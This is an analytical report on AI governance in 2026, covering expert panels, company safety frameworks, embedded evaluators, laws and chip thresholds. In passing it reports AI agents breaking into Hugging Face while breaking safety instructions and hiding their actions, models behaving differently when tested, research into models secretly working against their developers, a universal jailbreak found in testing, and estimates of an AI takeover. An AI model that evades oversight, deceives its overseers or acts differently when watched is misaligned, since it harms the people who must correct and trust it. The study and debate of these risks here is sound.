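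The 2026 edition, published in February, concluded that AI systems were still improving quickly, especially in mathematics, programming and tasks they carry out alone, but continued to fail at some simple things. Several companies had added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Pre-release tests had become less reliable, partly because models could more often distinguish a test from real use. Developers were combining several protections because no single one was dependable.

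Governments that commission a report do not promise to act on it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, less than two weeks before a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created a second assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on 26 August 2025. It adopted the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote. The resolution also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings.

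The agreement did not last until the members were appointed. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. According to the news aggregator Particle.news, the United States then asked for a recorded vote and argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The United Nations recorded 117 votes for the list and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

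The members serve for three years in a personal capacity and come from 37 countries. Two are American, despite their government's vote. Some work in the private sector or for governments. All must disclose conflicts of interest, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, three months after its first meeting. The report presents its contents as a "broad consensus" that no member had to endorse in every detail. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National. This requirement makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it could also keep out new or disputed evidence. The panel reduces this problem by reporting conflicting results.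 On jobs, for example, it cites American data showing a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect.

The panel warned above all that protections are not keeping up with what AI can do. It found that the companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but found that people rarely measure whether these work. It did not address military AI, because its founding resolution excludes it.

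The report gave governments a common starting point for the first dialogue, scheduled for Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres told them not to delay agreeing on common rules. The panel's first full annual report should be ready for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

In between, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish briefs on particular subjects. The first, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident*, came out on 21 September and dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers had long said that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that let it. The panel argued that all three had now occurred together in a real system. It drew the immediate lesson that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current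 training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as a sign of safety.

The two assessments agree on most of this, but they are not independent. Bengio leads both, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main claims.

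### The evidence dilemma

One of these shared claims is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If a government regulates AI early, it has to rely on weak evidence and may choose the wrong rules. If it waits for clear evidence, it may act too late. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are the clearest example. If one turns out to be dangerous a year after its release, its developer cannot recall the copies.

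Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI models, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. A high score can mislead because the model may have seen the answers in training, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The panel also had trouble keeping up. The Hugging Face break-in became public in the month the preliminary report came out, but the brief about it did not appear until late September.

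A government cannot tell from the dilemma which mistake to prefer. Supporters of a restriction can say that waiting for proof would be too late, while opponents can say that the evidence is too weak. The biologists of the 1970s could start with strict rules and relax them later, because the laboratory strain of *E. coli* stayed much the same while they studied it. AI companies release new models every few months, so reassuring results from one may not apply to the next.

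It seems more promising to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as compulsory incident reports and outside tests. Such rules are useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small. The panel lists incident reporting and monitoring after release among the possible responses, and judges the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

### A comparison with the climate panel

The obvious model for the UN panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. The three bodies differ in how much governments control the text, how fast they work and where they get their data.

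| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line | Governments nominate advisers, but the experts decide the text | Governments appoint the members but do not approve the text |
| Speed | Five to seven years for a full assessment | About a year between full editions | Three months for the preliminary report, then annual reports and occasional briefs |
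| Data | Mostly from public agencies and universities | Published research and what companies disclose | Published research and what companies disclose |

Line-by-line approval lets a single government hold up a sentence, but makes it harder for governments to disown the result later. Some have still tried, as when the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused in December 2018 to "welcome" a climate report whose summary governments had approved two months earlier. The UN's AI panel was probably right to avoid this procedure, since the United States opposed the appointment of its members and could have blocked the text. The drawback is that the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, has not agreed to any of the findings.

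The AI panel also works much faster. The IPCC's last full assessment took from 2015 to 2023 and involved addressing more than 78,000 review comments on the first volume alone. The AI panel wrote its preliminary report with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards, which was reasonable for a preliminary report but made mistakes more likely to get through.

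Access to data is the most serious difference. Climate scientists get their temperature records and satellite measurements mostly from public bodies. In AI, private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025, and the UN panel found that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. Some checks also require access to a model's internal activity. Researchers can train a program to predict from that activity whether the model is being honest, for example, but outsiders can use it on a closed model only if the company gives them access. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had the same worry about atomic inspectors in 1946. More frequent reports will not solve this problem, but the auditors that Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors want to place inside companies might, if governments gave them enough power.

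### Do AI scientists form an epistemic community?

AI scientists as a whole do not form an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because they disagree about what their systems can become.

LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, rejects the fear of extinction. He argues that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn too little about the physical world to reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers will be able to design safer systems when they build more capable ones. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, but he takes the opposite view from LeCun on policy. He signed the pause letter and told the US Senate in 2023 that AI needed regulation, partly because he thinks unreliable systems are dangerous too.

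In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that people and organisations will take decades to adopt AI widely, as they did with electricity, which leaves time to adapt. They want governments to make society more resilient and are wary of restricting access to powerful models, which they think would concentrate power in a few companies.

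The UN panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. This is evidence against the view that language models would soon stall, but it is little evidence of how fast hospitals or factories will change. The panel distinguishes access to AI from its adoption, and notes that cost, missing skills and resistance to change slow adoption. The Hugging Face incident lends some support to both sides. Agents broke out and attacked another company, much as Bengio had feared, but the panel's first lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, the kind of ordinary protection that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

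Surveys show that AI researchers disagree widely about the long-term effects of advanced AI. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10 per cent or more. Most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The answers are old for such a fast-moving field, and respondents had no agreed method for estimating these chances.

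Some individual estimates from 2026 are much higher. The AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a high risk that AI systems will take power from humans within three years. He says the chance of a takeover would be about even if companies built AI as fast as they could. He also says that any figure is a personal judgement, because no model or historical comparison can supply one. People who give public lectures on the danger are not a random sample of the field either.

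The scientists who sign the warnings come closer to Haas's definition. They want to prevent a catastrophe, share a theory of how people could lose control of AI, and increasingly ask for the same measures, such as outside auditors, incident reports and a way to slow development. They could be an epistemic community within AI research, as the Keynesians were within economics. They fit the definition least well on shared standards of validity, because there is no agreed test of whether a model is safe, and experts interpret the same incident differently.

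Haas also expected such a community to back down when the evidence went against it. Bengio changed his mind about the danger when ChatGPT was more capable than he had expected. Nobody knows whether he and his co-signatories would change back if several years passed without serious harm.

### Scientists who work for the companies

In September 2026 staff at several AI companies were urging their executives to pause development until proper protections were in place, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to sell shares to the public within a year and feared Chinese competition. They also worried that agreeing with each other to slow down could break competition law.

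It is hard to tell which way a financial interest biases a scientist's public statements. A researcher with shares might play down a danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it because a frightening product sounds powerful. The company scientists who helped write the September paper suggested a speed limit that could reduce their employers' profits, which is some evidence that they were sincere. But a limit that applied to everyone might also protect whichever company was ahead.

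The warnings of individual employees are harder to explain as marketing. That same month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI do what people intend. Hubinger agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 per cent, though he considered the risk from present models low. According to Coxon, such people stay because they think no other company would act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first. If so, their fear of AI may even be their reason for continuing to build it.

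Some people hold several of these roles at once. Christiano helped invent a method of training chatbots on human ratings, then led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, though he gave his lectures in a personal capacity. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave governments with advisers who had never seen how the leading companies work. But a government that relies on these scientists needs its own access to the companies' data to check their advice.

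## AI companies' own rules and the states' response

The physicists who discovered fission mostly worked at universities and research institutes, and those who later built the bomb worked for a government that owned whatever they made. Firms ran the American bomb factories, but under government contract. Most researchers at the frontier of AI, by contrast, work for private companies, which pay for the computing power, own the model weights and decide when to release a model, to whom and with what protections. These companies usually understand their models better than any official does, but they also earn money by selling them.

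### From staged release to safety frameworks

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, but released only a small version. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion column, recalls that the company feared fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August while it looked for signs of misuse, and the full model in November. The column treats the episode as a false alarm and holds it against Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director and now head of Anthropic. Although GPT-2 looks harmless today, the nine-month delay had few drawbacks, and OpenAI could not have recalled the model once people had downloaded it. A better criticism is that the company had no published rule for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release.

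Safety frameworks are supposed to provide such rules. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

A framework sets capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the protections each one requires. The company tests each new model against these thresholds. If the model has crossed one, or the company cannot rule it out, the company must add the required protections before release. In May 2025 Anthropic's evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices in this way, so the company released it under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces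 updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, another threshold concerned help to a "moderately-resourced state program" developing chemical and biological weapons.

An AI company sets its own safety thresholds, tests its models against them and chooses the protections, and it can change all three. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported an early example. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs it would test for, by the time a model reached the third. When Claude Opus 4 reached the third, the company had published only general thresholds for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The breach was fairly small, but it showed that a company could let a promise lapse without anyone outside it having to agree.

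A much larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate protections. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had given itself a similar option in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. The companies' reasoning has some merit, since a careful company that stops alone may leave less careful ones in front. But a company is most tempted to cut corners when its rivals are close behind, and Anthropic's pledge would no longer apply in that situation.

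### The calls to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from AI company employees, asked the US government to make sure that it could slow AI development if necessary. It did not call for an immediate halt. The reasoning was roughly that if no company would stop alone, the government could make them all slow down together. Competition law made it hard for the companies to arrange this among themselves.

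On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up the employees' phrase in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

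He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that

1. companies admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees,
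2. companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way, and
3. democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

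Governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. The Blaze's columnist suspected that the plan would protect established companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than new competitors can. Any expensive rule carries that risk, but the objection is weaker for rules that apply only to companies training the largest models, since training them already takes an enormous budget.

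### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside groups had tested AI models for years, but mostly when the models were finished or nearly finished. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can also check how the company trains its models and uses them internally, and whether staff follow its published rules. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a large bank because its managers know more about its risks than outsiders can. The comparison is imperfect because banks cannot choose or dismiss their supervisors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI selected their own evaluators.

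The first evaluators came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The two companies interpreted the same promise differently, as Anthropic's terms for METR and OpenAI's terms for Apollo show.

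| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
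| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require cuts in narrow categories | OpenAI can ask for cuts to protect confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. This reason is plausible. METR, one of the evaluators, is allowed to say publicly that a redaction went too far, but not to reveal what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish.

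OpenAI's arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

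The work looks useful. Apollo will examine whether training has rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice models doing so. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the four organisations good choices but noted that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

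A separate METR study of Anthropic gives an idea of what such access can reveal. METR worked with internal data and staff interviews for about 11 weeks and reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers believed help from AI was much of the reason. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that some METR staff disagreed or were unsure, and that Anthropic's cuts to the report kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

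Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and made the report harder to check. In his statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could also help other companies go faster. Both reasons may be sound, but the second makes outside oversight harder, because the facts that would best show whether AI development is running out of control are often those that would help a competitor speed up.

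METR does not accept payment from the companies, but they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. If Anthropic dismissed METR, Anthropic would face some embarrassment, but METR would lose the access its research depends on.

### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. The company had also postponed the general release of some advanced models, although it had announced two new ones, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

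Six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic's shares had started trading on 19 November, and the company's value briefly reached $2 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Delaying its next product less than two weeks after its stock-market debut is a real sacrifice. But smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic alone decides whether it has done enough to start again.

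Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable, so researchers can look for problems before the model influences its successors. Amodei proposed a longer initial wait of 60 to 90 days for a future law, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

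*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that accompanied the announcement, outlined what such a law should contain. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test it. Regulators could block its training, internal use or release. The law would also require embedded evaluators, set speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control the general pace of development. Amodei still rejected a full pause because he feared that authoritarian states would get ahead and believed that companies could build AI safely.

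The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would notice in time if it could not. The blogger supports the proposed law but wants to know who would judge the risk reports, since a determined company could write one that satisfied the rules and revealed little.

OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published their own essay the same day. They proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with new protections required before a system crosses each threshold. They argued that people might be unable to understand or challenge the decisions of a far more capable system, even one designed to follow instructions. The proposal extends the logic of a safety framework to the whole industry, but Business Standard points out that there is no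 agreed way to measure how far a system exceeds human abilities. Without one, a regulator could not enforce the limits.

### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union has the most demanding law. Its AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, try to provoke harmful behaviour from the model in tests, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the European market.

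The Act does not set out in detail how to do all this, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs. Under the code's safety and security chapter, each company is to write a framework with risk levels, tests and matching protections, much like the frameworks that companies had already written for themselves. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing the code or by other means. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

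The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, it can send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office, which may then demand information or test the model. The experts cannot order a company to do anything themselves, but they have more influence than the UN panel because their warnings go to an office with legal powers.

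US states have acted on AI before Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. Both states can penalise companies that break these laws, but neither law limits how fast a company may improve its models. Other state laws deal with particular uses of AI. Since January 2026, for instance, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups of workers.

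Laws that require a framework let the company decide much of its content. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will give regulators one version and follow another. That may be too suspicious, since a legal document and an internal policy can differ for good reasons. But if inspectors can enforce only the legal document, they will have little control over the internal policy.

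States can also sue AI companies, as California did with OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations, but the case could reveal more of OpenAI's internal records than a voluntary evaluator could publish.

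### The White House accord and the new Congress

The Trump administration preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 the president and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the problems are fixed.

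The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, because the public promise may have had some effect. OpenAI cited the accord when it let in its four evaluators. But the government has no penalty for a company that ignores the accord.

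A law would have to pass Congress, where the elections of November 2026 changed the party balance. In a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin said the Democrats would have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If they all supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes a bill usually needs to pass the Senate. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House.

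Wiblin, who wants much stricter rules, doubts a strong bill could get that far. He expects more from measures that already have support in both parties, such as forcing companies to protect their model weights from theft. Congress could also attach AI provisions to the annual defence bill, which a president finds hard to veto. Senators can question nominees for jobs that involve AI, and committees can make company staff testify under oath. Wiblin thinks overriding a veto would probably take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack.

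Congress must also decide what happens to the state laws. The AI industry has pressed for federal pre-emption, which would stop states from making their own rules. A 2025 attempt failed to win even 50 votes in the Senate, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A single national standard would be simpler for companies to follow, but a weak one that blocked state rules could leave the country with less regulation than it has now.

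### The government institutes

Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests frontier models. Britain set up its institute around the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department and has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading AI companies. The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. It is part of the Department of Commerce's standards agency, tests models for risks to national security and helps develop ways to measure them.

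Both bodies usually rely on the developer's agreement to test a model before its release, and neither can forbid the release. Expert bodies assess models and sometimes inspect a company's protections, but they don't make the decisions.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The British institute found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, a task that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. In six hours, its testers also found a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's protections against cyber misuse. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on the company's word.

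The institute's work was still valuable, because OpenAI learned of a serious weakness before millions of people could use the model. A company that wants to avoid a scandal has good reason to listen to such capable testers. The arrangement works less well when fixing the remaining problem would be expensive or would delay a launch, because the developer then decides whether the testers have had enough time.

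More staff and money would help, and Wiblin considers the American centre the likely home of any future regulation. He also suggests that China may be stealing American model weights, which would give it fuller access to them than the companies allow the US government's testers. Nobody has shown publicly how much China has taken.

An institute that gained the power to block releases might become less effective in some ways, because engineers may speak more openly to testers who cannot punish them. Governments could keep testing and enforcement in separate offices, but the testers would at least need a legal right to see the final version of a model and enough time to examine it.

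### How far companies can govern themselves

The best argument for company rules is that they can take effect quickly. Anthropic had evaluators at work about five weeks after Amodei promised them, while New York's law takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares AI and politics to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* trying to hurry a tree-like creature that takes a day to say hello. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his September call for companies to set standards voluntarily while legislators did their work. Companies also know things that a legislator could not, such as which internal uses of a model are risky.

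Amodei adds that good practices spread through competition, which he calls a "race to the top". When a researcher joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The embedded evaluators are a fair test of his theory. OpenAI said within a day that it would copy the idea and did so within about nine weeks, but on weaker terms. Competition seems to have spread the practice more than the access evaluators need to make it effective.

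Anthropic also has to stay near the front of the field for its example to have much influence, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The company's safety strategy therefore gives it a reason to join the race it wants to slow. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The November delay supports his claim, but the February rewrite of the pledge counts against it.

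Amodei no longer claims that company rules are enough. In June Anthropic proposed a federal framework under which developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder, an official system would rate and assign evaluators, which would prevent companies from choosing a lenient one. This would correct the main weakness of the current arrangements, which is that companies choose their own evaluators.

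NIH could turn the biologists' recommendations into binding rules in 1976 because it paid for most of their research. AI companies get their money from customers and investors, so a government that wants to hold them to their promises will usually need a law.

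## AI chips compared with uranium and plutonium

Any law that limits AI development needs something officials can measure. Nuclear inspectors weigh uranium and plutonium, and many proposals for AI would have inspectors count chips. The comparison works fairly well for making chips but less well for using them.

### How nuclear inspectors count

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a country might be able to make a bomb. The amount allows for material lost in processing. The agency also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb.

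| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20% uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

These times apply only if the country has already built the necessary plants, practised with substitute materials and made the rest of the bomb. Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how much missing material they must be able to notice, and the conversion time to decide how soon they must notice it. They therefore need to check plutonium metal much more often than ordinary reactor fuel.

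The plant's operator records what comes in, what goes out and what remains. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras between visits. Powders and liquids are hard to measure exactly. At a plant that handled eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of one part in a thousand could hide a significant quantity. A country might take that much at once or a little at a time, so inspectors have to look for both.

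The numbers are partly a matter of convention. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about who might steal the material. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so governments would argue about the change. The IAEA's values for uranium have not changed since 1980.

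### How many chips would count?

Inspectors might want to catch anyone training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes this as the level at which governments were starting to demand extra scrutiny. A 2023 US executive order used the same threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations. The training run then takes

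10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million days of work for a single chip. To finish in 90 days, a company would need about 32,000 chips. If each drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, they would need 45 megawatts in all.

Faster chips reduce the number needed. American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on sales to China that covers chips such as Nvidia's H200, sets a limit of 21,000. About 24,500 chips at that limit could do the same training run in 90 days, if they spent as much of their time on useful work. A company would need fewer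 than 13,000 chips if they were two and a half times as fast as the H100.

The United States now has a rule that sets something close to a significant quantity for chips. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply a data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. On the assumptions above, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is cautious if the concern is a single enormous training run. But it is much harder to say what 750 chips are enough for than it is for the IAEA to justify its 8 kg by the amount needed for a bomb.

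### Why the threshold moves

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing, so the number of chips needed falls even if the chips do not change. How far it falls depends heavily on how fast the algorithms improve, as this calculation for the 90-day run shows.

| Time since the original run | Half the compute each year | A third each year | A fifth each year |
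|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 32,000 chips | 32,000 chips | 32,000 chips |
| After one year | 16,000 | 10,700 | 6,400 |
| After two years | 8,000 | 3,600 | 1,300 |
| After three years | 4,000 | 1,200 | 260 |

If the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, the run drops below 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in a little over two years, and below the 750-chip threshold in about three and a half years.

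Belfield says governments mean to raise their thresholds over time, so that the rules cover only the few largest models. That makes sense if the newest models are the dangerous ones, because nobody knows yet what they can do. But if the danger is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, regulators have to lower the threshold as that ability becomes cheaper. The rules would then cover many more companies and data centres, and inspectors would face the cost problem that Moore describes for plutonium, probably on a larger scale.

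Better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips to train even more capable systems. Limiting a country's chips can therefore keep it behind the leaders, but may not stop it from reaching a given level of capability. Belfield accepts that his proposals for controlling compute would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly.

### Chips as a controlled material

Very few companies can make the best AI chips. Belfield reports that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. All the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement to restrict supply would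 need few members.

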